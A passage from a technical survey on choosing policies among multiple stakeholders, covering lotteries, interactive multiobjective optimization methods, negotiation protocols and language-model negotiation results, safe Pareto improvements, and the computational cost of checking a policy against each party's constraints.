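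This is a practical concern in davidad's draft, where stakeholders review the solver's choice before deployment. If the draw comes before the review, the losers can vote against the result. The parties can instead review every policy in the lottery, vote on the lottery as a whole, and have the system automatically deploy whichever policy the beacon selects. Something outside the computation, such as a contract or control of the hardware, must still enforce the result.

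The parties could also limit the lottery to policies that leave every party clearly better off than no deal. If each policy had to give both sides at least 1 point, only Balanced would remain. The worse-off side would then get 4 instead of 4.5, and the parties would lose the whole gain from randomizing. Frequent draws preserve more of that gain, because a party that walks out after a bad day also gives up its chance of good days later. But they don't help with permanent decisions, such as where to build a hospital.

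Automatic deployment has its own risk, because new evidence may show that the selected policy is dangerous. The parties will probably want an emergency stop, but a party that loses the draw could misuse it. The parties can reduce that temptation by agreeing in advance that a stop leads to a fixed safe policy and never to another draw.

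## Letting decision-makers explore the frontier step by step

Parties who do not want a formula to make the final choice can search the frontier themselves. They name the scores they want, the computer returns a Pareto-optimal policy close to that request, and they revise the request after seeing the trade-offs it requires. Researchers call this interactive multiobjective optimization and the list of requested scores a **reference point**.

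The parties could also explore the frontier by adjusting weights, but weights are hard to interpret. *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method*, a 2016 paper on conservation planning, points out that choosing a weight requires deciding how much of one objective makes up for a loss in another, a question that generally has no answer. Adjusting weights also has uneven effects. In the delivery example, any operator weight between 0.25 and 0.5 selects Balanced, and any higher weight selects Fast.

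### Turning a request into a policy

Returning the achievable value vector closest to the request fails when the request is too modest. Suppose the parties ask for (5, 3.5). A lottery with probabilities of 31.25% for Fast, 31.25% for Balanced and 37.5% for Careful gives exactly those scores, so the distance is zero and the method returns (5, 3.5), even though Balanced alone gives both sides more.

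The **achievement function**, which Andrzej Wierzbicki introduced around 1980, avoids this. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, writes it for scores that the parties want to maximize. For a request $r$, a value vector $v$ gets

$$s(v) = \min_i \, w_i (v_i - r_i) + \rho \sum_i w_i (v_i - r_i)$$

The positive weights $w_i$ put the scores on a common scale, and $\rho$ is a small positive number such as 0.0001. The first term is the smallest surplus over the request, which is negative if some party gets less than it asked for. The second term breaks ties.

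A policy that maximizes $s$ is Pareto-optimal wherever the request lies. If another policy gave one party more and nobody less, no surplus would shrink, so the first term of $s$ could not fall and the second would rise. That policy would have a higher $s$, so the first could not have been a maximizer. Minimizing a plain distance to the request does not guarantee Pareto optimality, because it treats a score above the request as an error. *A new achievement scalarizing function based on parameterization in multiobjective optimization* (2012) describes an achievement scalarizing function as minimizing the distance to a request that is out of reach and maximizing it otherwise.

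With equal weights, the best answer in the delivery example gives both sides the same surplus. For the request (7, 4), this means $x - 7 = y - 4$. Between Balanced and Fast the frontier is $y = 10 - x$, so $x = 6.5$ and $y = 3.5$.

| Request | Answer | Surplus for each side | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (4.5, 4.5) | −0.5 | 75% Balanced, 25% Careful |
| (7, 4) | (6.5, 3.5) | −0.5 | 87.5% Balanced, 12.5% Fast |
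| (5, 3.5) | (5.625, 4.125) | +0.625 | 93.75% Balanced, 6.25% Careful |

If the parties accept lotteries, each answer requires solving one linear program. This is the egalitarian program with the request replacing the disagreement point and every party's limits remaining as constraints. If the request is the disagreement point and the weights are equal, the answer is the egalitarian solution.

The function also works without lotteries. In the hospital example, the request (5, 5) returns the central site, which no weighted sum can find. More generally, parties who request the exact scores of a Pareto-optimal policy get those scores back, unless an alternative's net total gain is large enough relative to the largest loss to any party. If $\rho$ is 0.0001 and the weights are all 1, the gain must be more than 10,000 times that loss.

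### What the main methods ask for

In the **reference point method**, the user specifies a desired level for every score. With $k$ scores, the method returns up to $k+1$ Pareto-optimal solutions, one for the user's request and the others for requests shifted slightly in each direction, so that the user can compare nearby solutions.

In **NIMBUS**, the user starts from a current solution and specifies how each score should change. Each score can improve, improve up to a stated level, stay the same, fall as far as a stated bound, or change freely. At least one score must improve, and at least one must be allowed to get worse. From (4.5, 4.5), a user might ask for the operator's score to improve and let the residents' score fall to 4, which leads to Balanced. *Synchronous approach in interactive multiobjective optimization* (2006) turns the same choices into several optimization problems, so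 the user can compare several solutions per round.

**Navigation** methods let the user move towards a solution or along the frontier while the display updates. In the NAUTILUS family, the user starts at a poor outcome and improves all the scores together. Suppose the delivery parties start at (0, 0) and move halfway to Balanced, reaching (3, 2). If no score may fall from then on, the operator can still reach up to 8 and the residents up to 5. Each step narrows these ranges until the parties reach the frontier.

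| Method | What the user gives | What the computer does each round | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | A desired level for each score | Solves up to $k+1$ achievement problems | When the user is satisfied |
| NIMBUS | A class for each score, with levels or bounds | Solves one to four problems | When the user is satisfied |
| E-NAUTILUS | A choice among a few displayed points | Updates the ranges still within reach | After a number of rounds set at the start, which the user can change |

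E-NAUTILUS is fast because it works from a precomputed list of Pareto-optimal solutions, such as an approximate Pareto set, but its answers can only be as good as that list.

### Software and learned policies

DESDEO is an open-source Python framework for interactive methods, developed mainly at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. Its core handles problems defined by formulas, data or simulations, and passes them to existing solvers. The developers consider this core stable enough for research and applications, but are still building the web interface that non-programmers would need. *DESDEO 2.0* (Misitano, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports that users can model a problem once and then switch between methods. The occupancy program is an ordinary linear program, so an analyst could in principle model a small Markov decision process in DESDEO.

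Most multi-objective reinforcement learning methods either require the user's preferences before training or produce a set of policies to choose from afterwards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes an exception, in which the user sets a target and the agent learns a mixture of policies whose average reward is as close to it as possible. Because the method minimizes the distance to the target, a modest target can produce a mixture that could be improved on some objectives without doing worse on others. The user has to keep raising the target to find out whether such an improvement is possible.

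Once a system has learned the frontier, users who change their minds can pick a different policy without retraining, as *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) points out. *IMO$^3$* (2022) combines questions to the user with recorded data, but it measures success only by the policy chosen at the end, not by the quality of those shown along the way. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) lets users revise an ideal target and a strict limit for each objective, and searches for good regions they may have overlooked.

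### How people use these methods

*An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties* (Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) tested three methods on 164 students at the University of Málaga. Each student used one method to balance economic, social and environmental scores in a sustainability problem. The students rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

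| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 44 | 56 |
| Had to work hard | 3.84 | 4.27 | 4.60 |
| Felt tired | 2.95 | 4.34 | 4.25 |
| Satisfied with the chosen solution | 5.14 | 5.68 | 4.81 |
| Stopped before a fourth round | 0% | about 45% | about 36% |
| Started again from the beginning | 9.4% | 43.2% | 18% |
| Stopped because the solution was satisfactory | 78% | 91% | 71% |

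E-NAUTILUS users spent the most time, about 16 minutes versus 14 for the other two groups, but felt the least tired. NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with their final solution, even though many had restarted. Afsar and colleagues conclude that a method without trade-offs suits the early rounds, when people are learning what is possible, and that classification suits the later fine-tuning. But the students had no real stake in the outcome, and the study measured their satisfaction without analysing which solutions they chose.

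*Abstracts of Journal Articles of Kaisa Miettinen* summarizes some industrial uses of interactive methods. A supply chain manager set order sizes for 94 items by exploring trade-offs for only ten representative ones. In a pump design problem, where a single simulation took 16 to 20 hours and could fail, the search followed the expert's requests in directions where no simulation failed. The interactive method could save days of computing. These are single cases without a comparison group.

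Ceyhan replaces the numerical request with ordinary language. In ParetoChat, a language model translates remarks such as "find a solution between 2 and 3" into settings for an optimizer. Ceyhan tested it with an AI agent as the decision-maker. The agent could learn how much it valued a solution only by looking at that solution. On a knapsack problem with three objectives and nonlinear preferences, the agent looked at 6.6 solutions on average with ParetoChat and 25 with the reference point method. Its final choice fell short of the best available value by 3.3% of the range with ParetoChat and by 0.7% with the reference point method. All the methods took about eight rounds.

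At the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, a user explored past assignments of orders to couriers. One session, with 349 orders and 284 couriers, took seven requests. A balanced plan had 166 minutes of total delivery delay and 340 minutes of travel to pick-ups. Prioritizing short delays cut the delay to 144 minutes but raised travel to 381, while prioritizing short travel cut travel to 286 minutes but raised the delay to 368. The user then explored plans between these two extremes.

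In a second session, the user asked three times for the lowest possible delivery delay, and each time the language model used a weighted sum, which does not put delay strictly first. It switched to the right method only when the user named it. The optimizer then returned a plan worse than the previous one on pick-up delay and no better on anything else. ParetoChat shows its settings, so the user could see the mistranslation, but had to know enough to correct it.

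### The first point shown

People often settle near whatever they see first, a bias called anchoring. *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* compared two methods on a problem with three objectives. The starting point influenced people who used the Zionts–Wallenius method, which infers weights from a series of pairwise judgements, but had no significant effect on people who could search freely. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, a later experiment with 320 people, found that a starting point suggested by an analyst can also distort the answers the analyst uses to infer a person's preferences.

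Miettinen, Delgado-Antequera and Ojalehto designed their NAUTILUS Navigator to avoid anchoring by starting from a poor outcome that nobody would want to keep. It is plausible that this works, but Afsar and colleagues' study can't confirm it for the related E-NAUTILUS because it did not compare the chosen solutions. In a negotiation, the parties could run the exploration twice, from opposite ends of the frontier. If the two runs end at different outcomes, the starting point is influencing the choice.

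### Several people, one solver

Most interactive methods assume one person who weighs all the objectives. When each score belongs to a different party, nobody wants to be the one who lets a score fall. The simplest adaptation is for each party to request a level for its own score only, but this rewards exaggeration. Between Balanced and Fast, if the operator requests $a$ and the residents request $b$, equal weights give the operator

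$$x = \frac{10 + a - b}{2}$$

Each extra point the operator requests therefore raises its score by half a point. If the operator asks for 7 and the residents ask for 4, the operator gets 6.5. If it asks for 9 instead, it gets 7.5, but if the residents respond by asking for 6, its score returns to 6.5.

Someone has to cap the requests, and the natural cap is each party's best possible score. Parties who request strategically then both ask for their maximum, (10, 6), so the procedure reduces to a fixed rule. With equal weights, the result is (7, 3). With weights of 1/10 and 1/6, which put the two scores on the same scale, it is (6.25, 3.75), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

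*Reference point approach for multiple decision makers* (2005) uses requests to inform a group instead of deciding for it. For each option on a finite list, it identifies the requests that would make that option the best answer. With equal weights and no lotteries among the three delivery policies, Balanced is selected whenever the operator's request is between 4 points below and 6 points above the residents'. If the operator can request anything from 0 to 10 and the residents anything from 0 to 6, Balanced covers 83% of the possible pairs, Fast 13% and Careful 3%. The parties can see that Balanced is the best answer to a wide range of requests before anyone commits to one.

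Other group methods build the parties' preferences into the search. Miettinen describes one that helped two decision-makers agree on the composition of a steel, given six objectives, though two people designing the same steel probably have less to disagree about than an operator and its neighbours. DESDEO 2.0 includes group methods, but ParetoChat does not. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) called negotiation during planning or learning "still unexplored territory". Negotiation between software agents is a separate approach with its own literature.

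The order of moves can matter as much as the requests. Suppose the delivery parties start at (0, 0) and take two steps, neither of which may lower a score. The first step covers half the distance to a point on the frontier. If the operator moves first, it heads for Fast and reaches (5, 0), and the residents then choose (5, 4.33). If the residents move first, they head for Careful and reach (0, 3), and the operator then chooses (7, 3). Each side does better by moving last. The parties can reduce this advantage by taking turns with many small steps, or remove it by submitting sealed requests at the same time.

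### Exploration or a fixed rule

The best argument for exploration is that people often don't know what they can have. In Afsar and colleagues' study, 99 of the 164 students said some solution had surprised them. Of the 56 who used the reference point method, only seven ended with a solution close to the one they had first imagined. A party that states its limits before seeing any trade-offs may insist on something it would gladly give up after seeing them.

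With a fixed rule, anyone with the same inputs can recompute the answer, but two interactive sessions on the same model can end at different policies, depending on which point was shown first, who moved last and how patient everyone was. Parties are also easier to steer when they are tired. ARIA's call asked for a bargaining solution in a reasonable number of iterations, and for human parties that number seems to be small, since many students stopped within three rounds.

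When parties combine exploration with a bargaining rule, the order matters. If they explore before agreeing on a rule, each will support the rule that favours it. In the delivery example, the operator would back the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the residents the egalitarian one. Agreeing on the rule first prevents this, but a party can still learn from exploring which limit to claim. Under the Nash rule, residents who falsely claim to need at least 5 points move the outcome from (6, 4) to (3, 5).

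Ceyhan's plan for future work suggests a way to limit both problems. Decision-makers would explore historical or synthetic cases, and the optimizer would later apply the preferences inferred from those sessions to live decisions. The delivery parties could likewise practise on last year's traffic, then fix their scores, limits and bargaining rule before anyone computes next year's frontier. This works best if the parties can't easily predict next year's frontier from last year's. Otherwise, the practice rounds show them the same opportunities to misreport.

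## Negotiation between agents compared with a central solver

In the methods described so far, one program collects every party's scores or answers and computes the outcome. Each party can instead appoint a software agent to bargain for it, and the agents exchange offers until they agree. The choice affects who learns what, how good the deal is and what happens if the parties don't reach one.

### Alternating offers

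In the protocol that the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two sides take turns proposing deals until one accepts the other's proposal. Delay must leave them worse off, or neither would have a reason to settle.

Suppose each rejection carries a 10% risk that the talks collapse and leave both sides with 0. The operator then needs to offer the residents only 90% of what they would get from their own next proposal, and the residents can reason the same way. If the operator proposes $(x_1, y_1)$ and the residents propose $(x_2, y_2)$, this gives

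$$y_1 = \delta\, y_2, \qquad x_2 = \delta\, x_1, \qquad \delta = 0.9$$

With lotteries allowed, the operator proposes about (6.30, 3.70) and the residents propose about (5.67, 4.11). Whoever hears the first proposal accepts it.

The two equations also imply that $x_1 y_1 = x_2 y_2$, so both proposals have the same product of gains. They lie on either side of the point with the largest product and approach it as the risk of collapse shrinks. At a 1% risk they are (6.03, 3.97) and (5.97, 4.01). Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proved in 1986 that the limit is the Nash solution, which here is Balanced at (6, 4).

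Self-interested bargaining can therefore reach the policy that a central solver would choose, but the agents need to know each other's scores to work out these offers. The result also doesn't extend neatly to larger groups. Rasmusen notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) that no model of this kind has become standard for more than two parties.

### Monotonic concession

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin formalized a protocol closer to everyday haggling. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes and extends it. In the original protocol, both sides announce a proposal at the same time. In each later round, a side either repeats its proposal or concedes by proposing something better for the other side. The talks succeed when one side likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, and fail if neither side concedes in a round.

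A rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen determines who should concede. If $x_i$ is party $i$'s current proposal and $x_j$ is the other side's, party $i$'s willingness to risk a breakdown is

$$Z_i = \frac{g_i(x_i) - g_i(x_j)}{g_i(x_i)}$$

Each party calculates the share of its hoped-for gain that it would lose by giving in. The party with the lower share concedes, by just enough that the other party must concede next. If the shares are equal, both concede.

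When only Fast, Balanced and Careful are available and lotteries are not allowed, both sides start with $Z = 1$, concede at the same time and agree on Balanced in the second round. Adding two deterministic policies, Brisk at (8, 2) and Gentle at (3, 5), makes the negotiation longer.

| Round | Operator proposes | Residents propose | Operator's $Z$ | Residents' $Z$ | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
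| 1 | Fast (10, 0) | Careful (0, 6) | 1 | 1 | Both |
| 2 | Brisk (8, 2) | Gentle (3, 5) | 0.625 | 0.6 | Residents |
| 3 | Brisk (8, 2) | Balanced (6, 4) | 0.25 | 0.5 | Operator |
| 4 | Balanced (6, 4) | Balanced (6, 4) | | | Agreement |

The side whose proposal has the smaller product of gains always concedes, so the talks end at the proposal with the largest product on the list. In round 2, for example, the products are 16 for Brisk and 15 for Gentle.

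The rule can fail at the last step. Suppose the two districts that need a hospital can choose only North, at (10, 1), or South, at (1, 10). Both have $Z = 0.9$, so both should concede. But a district that holds out while the other concedes gets 10, and if both hold out, there is no hospital. Endriss explains that the agents can randomize at this step so that neither gains by deviating, but the outcome is no longer efficient.

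With more than two parties, it isn't clear what counts as a concession. Endriss compares seven definitions. The weakest requires only that the new proposal be better for one other party, so an agent can alternate between two proposals forever.

### A mediator with one draft

Real contracts often have too many clauses for anyone to list every possible deal. In *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) simulated two agents negotiating a contract with 100 optional clauses, which allows about $10^{30}$ contracts. The value of each clause depended on which others were included. A mediator started with a random draft and proposed changing one clause at a time. If both agents accepted the change, the mediator updated the draft. Otherwise, the mediator kept the old draft and tried another change.

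When each agent accepted only changes that benefited it, the final contract had 86% of the best possible joint value. The agents got stuck because reaching a better contract would first have made one of them worse off. When both were willing to accept some losses early on, they reached 98%. But an agent that refused all losses could exploit one that accepted some, getting 99% of its own best score and leaving the other with 51%.

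Klein and colleagues solved this by making the mediator flexible instead of the agents. The mediator sometimes builds on drafts that an agent has rejected, and the agents mark each vote as strong or weak. This raised the result to 99% of the best joint value, but agents could gain by marking every vote as strong. The mediator therefore also counts the changes each agent wins over the other's objection and limits how far ahead either can get. With this limit, truthful agents reached 98% of the best joint value, and an agent that exaggerated did worse than one that told the truth.

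### How the routes differ

| | Central solver | Offers between agents | Mediator with one draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | Zero, or a stated error | Zero in theory, often large in practice | 1% to 14% of joint value lost in Klein and colleagues' tests |
| Communication | Each party submits its scores once | Four rounds in the example | About 100 to 800 drafts |
| Information revealed | All scores, to the solver | Offers, to the other side | Votes, to the mediator |
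| Whom a party must trust | Whoever runs the solver | Its own agent | Whoever chooses the drafts |
| If there is no deal | Often a proof that none was possible | The disagreement point, with no explanation | The last accepted draft, if both sides can live with it |

Direct negotiation can be less private than it seems. Zeuthen's rule works only if each agent can calculate the other's willingness to risk a breakdown, which requires knowing the other's scores. Agents that don't know these scores have to infer them from offers, which gives each agent a reason to mislead the other. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) describes a competition that divided an extra point between each pair of agents according to how well each hid its preferences. Parties also have a reason to misreport their scores to a central solver, but the solver doesn't have to infer them from offers.

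A mediator sees only votes, so it learns less than a solver that collects full scores, though Klein and colleagues point out that votes on more drafts reveal more. A solver can also avoid collecting full scores at the start by asking only whether parties accept particular lotteries.

### How negotiating programs perform

Researchers have tested negotiating programs since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) reports an ANAC-style tournament with 17 agents and 38,080 sessions. The agents' agreement rates ranged from 50% to 100%, and the winner reached a deal in 92% of its sessions. Each side's score ran from 0 to 1, and the agents' average distances from the Pareto frontier ranged from 0.02 to 0.51. An agent's average distance rises almost one for one with its share of failed sessions, so most of the loss probably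 came from failed sessions rather than bad deals.

Simple strategies do surprisingly well in these competitions. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, tested one in three-party talks against three past winners. Their agent ranks all possible deals by its own preferences and moves down the list only when every opponent has made or accepted as many different offers as it has. It doesn't try to learn its opponents' preferences. It had the highest average score, 81.4 out of 100, but the runner-up scored 80.5, and the difference may be due to chance. Agreement rates for the four agents ranged from 90% to 99%.

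*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rules also beat complex opponent models in that year's supply-chain league. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues take their own result as a sign that the standard test problems are too easy, so the high scores may not carry over to harder negotiations.

### How language models perform

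Language models often reach agreement but bargain inefficiently. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations over five issues and computed the exact Pareto frontier for each. The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of them. The table compares those deals with one picked at random from all the deals both sides would accept.

| | Language models | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
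| Deals on the frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best outcome on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The models recovered a little joint value but were no better than chance on the other two measures. This was partly because they treated the other side's priorities as the same as their own. When Li and colleagues showed a model the same transcript but changed the model's interests, its accuracy in naming the other side's top priority changed by 15 percentage points.

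Knowing the other side's preferences may not be enough for an agent to negotiate well, either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents given these preferences described them accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers largely determined the outcome. Markets with images and several contract terms are also hard. In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards joint value. Models released since then may do better.

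It is less clear whether stronger models win more from weaker ones. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measured each model's average share of the surplus against five opponents. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 72.6% as a seller, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got 24.3% as a buyer. Flash gave up about two thirds of the remaining surplus in each round, and Pro gave up 43%. But Pro also had the lowest deal rate of any seller, 91.7%. These figures compare different roles, so they don't isolate the effect of a model's strength.

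In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agreement rates, the number of rounds and efficiency all differed significantly between tiers of models. The difference in efficiency was much weaker after accounting for losses from delay.

A model's size alone is a poor guide to how well it negotiates. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) placed nine older open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in a simulated freight market and compared each model's earnings with those of two strong conventional programs on the same side of the market. The language models earned significantly less in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly more. One 70-billion-parameter model had the highest average profit of any shipper, though not by a significant margin, while another of that size usually ran out of time and almost never made a deal. *[Re] Benchmarking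 LLM Capabilities in Negotiation* (2026), a reproduction study, likewise stresses that comparisons between models depend on context.

Unequal representation is still a reason for caution. If the operator can afford an agent that concedes more slowly, the residents may get a worse policy even though nobody's scores or limits have changed. A central solver's result doesn't depend on who has the better negotiator, although parties with more resources may still prepare their inputs better.

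### Combining negotiation with computation

One hybrid lets the agents negotiate first and then uses a solver to improve their deal. The solver treats the agreed scores as a new disagreement point and searches for a policy that gives everyone at least as much. Suppose the delivery agents overlook Balanced and agree on a fair coin toss between Fast and Careful, which gives (5, 3) on average. From that disagreement point, both the Nash and egalitarian rules select Balanced, and each side gains one point.

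Either side can refuse the solver's improvement and keep the original deal, so neither has to trust the solver's choice. But if the agents expect the solver to improve on their original deal, they will bargain harder over it, because the solver starts from that deal.

Another hybrid, which Endriss calls the one-step protocol, has each party submit one proposal and adopts the one with the largest product of gains. Each party's best strategy is to submit the deal it likes most among those with the largest possible product. The agents search for deals, but whatever compares the products still needs access to everyone's scores.

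Secure multiparty computation can do that comparison without showing anyone the scores. In a simple version, each party splits every score into random shares and sends one share to each of several servers. For example, the operator can split its 6 points for Balanced into 17, −4 and −7, and the residents can split their 4 into −9, 2 and 11. Each server adds the two shares it receives. The results are 8, −2 and 4, which sum to 10, the combined score for Balanced. Real systems use remainders after division by a large number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the score.

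Addition is fast because each server works alone, but multiplications and comparisons require the servers to exchange messages. Choosing the policy with the largest Nash product from a short menu is therefore much easier than solving a large linear program this way. The parties must also trust that the servers won't pool their shares. Encryption doesn't stop anyone from submitting false scores, and the selected policy reveals something about the scores used to choose it.

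### Safe Pareto improvements

Better agents may still fail to reach agreement. In the hospital standoff, each district may reasonably expect the other to give in, and if both hold out, both lose. They could agree beforehand to build at the central site, which gives each district 5, but a district that expects to win 10 would refuse.

A **safe Pareto improvement** is meant to avoid this problem by leaving the contest as it is and making its outcomes better. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates it with Chicken, a game where each player can dare or swerve. The players agree to play a symbolic version first and commit to real actions and payments that depend on its result.

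| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the symbolic game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Only the first player dares | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Only the second player dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This change preserves the players' incentives, so they should play both versions the same way. Neither player is worse off, whatever they would have done, and they don't have to agree on who would have won. The extra value comes from an action the second player would never choose alone. It produces payoffs of (8, 0) and lets the first player transfer 3 to the second.

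The method needs several conditions:

- The players can make binding joint commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards.
- Players never choose an action that is worse than another one whatever the other side does.
- Players treat two games with the same strategic structure alike, even if one is only symbolic.
- Better outcomes are available. For two players who can commit only to actions or to destroying some of their own payoff, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no improvement of this kind exists if two different default outcomes are already Pareto-optimal.

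The last condition rules out the hospital standoff, because North and South are both Pareto-optimal. Payments between the districts don't help, since both sites already give the highest possible total, 11. This is a serious limitation for policies computed from a frontier, because the parties will often be arguing over points already on it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside investor can help in almost any game whose total payoff varies. Suppose payoffs can be made in money. The districts commit to building a hospital even if both hold out in the symbolic game, and they sell an investor the right to the hospital's whole value of 11 in that case. If the investor thinks there is a 20% chance that both will hold out, the right is worth up to 2.2, which gives each district up to 1.1 whatever happens. The districts' incentives don't change, but the city always gets a hospital. The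 investor bears the risk that the districts will secretly coordinate to avoid both holding out.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers agents that can read each other's programs. The programs first work out what would happen by default. If that would be an inefficient clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. Rival parties may not accept the transparency this requires, and each agent must expect that the other won't respond to an offer to switch by bargaining harder.

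### Choosing a route for a high-stakes policy

The case for a central solver is stronger than the case for negotiation when the parties already need a shared world model and explicit limits to verify the policy. By sharing these, they give up much of the privacy that negotiation could protect, and the solver can avoid both missed gains and unnecessary breakdowns. In Li and colleagues' study, about 4% of the negotiations failed even though every scenario had a deal that both sides could accept. That failure rate might be tolerable for freight contracts but not for an electricity grid that needs an agreed policy by the evening.

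Negotiation makes more sense than a central solver when the parties can't express what they care about as scores, don't accept a common model, or have nobody they trust to run the solver. It can also bring up options the model leaves out. If the agents represent the parties in a high-stakes decision, the parties should at least limit how much each agent can concede and keep the power to reject its deal.

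The parties can also negotiate the model, the limits and the bargaining rule first, then make the solver's policy the default. It takes effect unless everyone accepts a replacement that passes the same checks, so failing to agree on a replacement leaves a Pareto-optimal policy in place instead of no deal. If all the parties prefer a replacement, the scores or the model must have left something out.

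## The cost of checking one policy against every party's constraint

Someone has to check a policy against every party's limits before the system runs it, whether the policy came from a solver or a negotiation. Checking usually takes far less computation than finding the policy, and the amount grows slowly with the number of parties. Neural network policies are the main exception. Passing these checks does not show that a policy is Pareto-optimal, which requires a separate proof.

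### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Dividing contracts equally between two districts without a lottery is NP-hard, but checking a proposed division takes only two additions.

A policy settles how the system acts in every state, which turns the Markov decision process into a **Markov chain**, where each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. Since no choices remain, a program can check the constraints one at a time. A search for a policy has to consider them all at once, because an action that helps with one constraint may break another.

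Suppose the model has a million states, and each of ten parties has a requirement about the order of events, which a five-state automaton can track. Each check combines the chain with one automaton, which gives at most 5 million product states, or 50 million across all ten checks. A joint search may have to track all ten automata at once, which gives up to $10^6 \times 5^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$ states. An eleventh party would add 5 million states to the checks but make the search space five times larger.

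The saving shrinks if the policy needs a large memory. If a policy tracks all ten automata, its memory becomes part of the Markov chain, which could then have as many states as the search did. The checker only has to consider the states the policy can reach, but there may still be too many to check.

### When the limits must hold together

Checking each requirement separately doesn't show how often all of them hold in the same run. If each of ten requirements holds in 99% of runs, all ten hold together in between 90% of runs, if no two failures coincide, and 99%, if all the failures occur in the same runs. Parties who need all ten to hold in 95% of runs would have to compute the joint probability, which can require building the full product of the automata.

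Several methods avoid that product. If every requirement holds with probability 1, they all hold together with probability 1. If every requirement only forbids certain states, the checker can merge the forbidden states into one set and compute the probability of ever entering it. The parties can also demand 99.5% for each of the ten requirements, which guarantees at least 95% for all ten together. A simulator can also follow all ten automata during each run and count the runs in which every requirement holds, storing only the ten current automaton states rather than all their combinations.

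### What each exact check costs

For a score with a deadline, the program starts from the initial probabilities and computes the probability of each state one step at a time. If each of the million states has ten possible successors, 50 steps take about 500 million multiplications. Every party can use the same probabilities, and weighting them by one party's rewards takes another 50 million multiplications.

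For the probability of ever reaching a collision, the program solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per state:

$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, x(s')$$

Here $P_\pi$ gives the transition probabilities under the policy, and $x$ is 1 in collision states and 0 in states from which no collision is possible. Parties who want to avoid different events need different systems of equations. A five-state automaton raises the number of unknowns to at most 5 million. Even without the automaton, storing the equations as a full table would take $10^{12}$ entries, so programs store only the nonzero ones and repeatedly improve an estimate of the solution. This method needs a sound stopping rule, for the same reason that value iteration does.

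The parties may also want a limit to hold for every model in a set, for example when they know only that the probability of a skid is between 1% and 3%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing this for human behaviour, by listing the ways people might behave and requiring the specification to hold for each. The program works backwards from the deadline, and in each state it gives the successors that are worst for the party as much probability as the ranges allow. The worst case can differ between parties, since light traffic may be worst for the residents, because the vehicles go faster, while heavy traffic is worst for the operator. Checking each party's limit separately still guarantees that every limit holds for every model in the set, but the checks can be too pessimistic because this calculation lets the probabilities change from step to step.

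The ranges can come from data. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes the usual method, which divides the allowed chance of error evenly among all the transitions and calculates a range for each. The ranges don't depend on anyone's objective, so the parties can share them, and each party needs to repeat only the worst-case calculation.

### How many simulated runs are enough

Simulation avoids storing the states. Suppose a program simulates $N$ independent runs and finds that a share $\hat p$ of them break a limit, while the true probability is $p$. Hoeffding's bound, published in 1963, limits the chance that the estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more:

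$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

If the parties accept a chance $\alpha$ of such an error, the right-hand side must be at most $\alpha$. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.01 and 99% confidence, this is about 26,500 runs.

All the parties can use the same runs. Their estimates are then not independent, since one unlucky batch of runs can mislead several parties at once. The union bound still applies, because the chance that at least one estimate is wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances. D'Argenio and colleagues use it for this reason when they estimate several objectives from the same runs. With $m$ constraints, each gets an error budget of $\alpha/m$, so

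$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

| Constraints | Runs for an error of 0.01 | Runs for an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,500 | 2.6 million |
| 10 | 38,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1,000 | 61,000 | 6.1 million |
| 1 million | 95,600 | 9.6 million |

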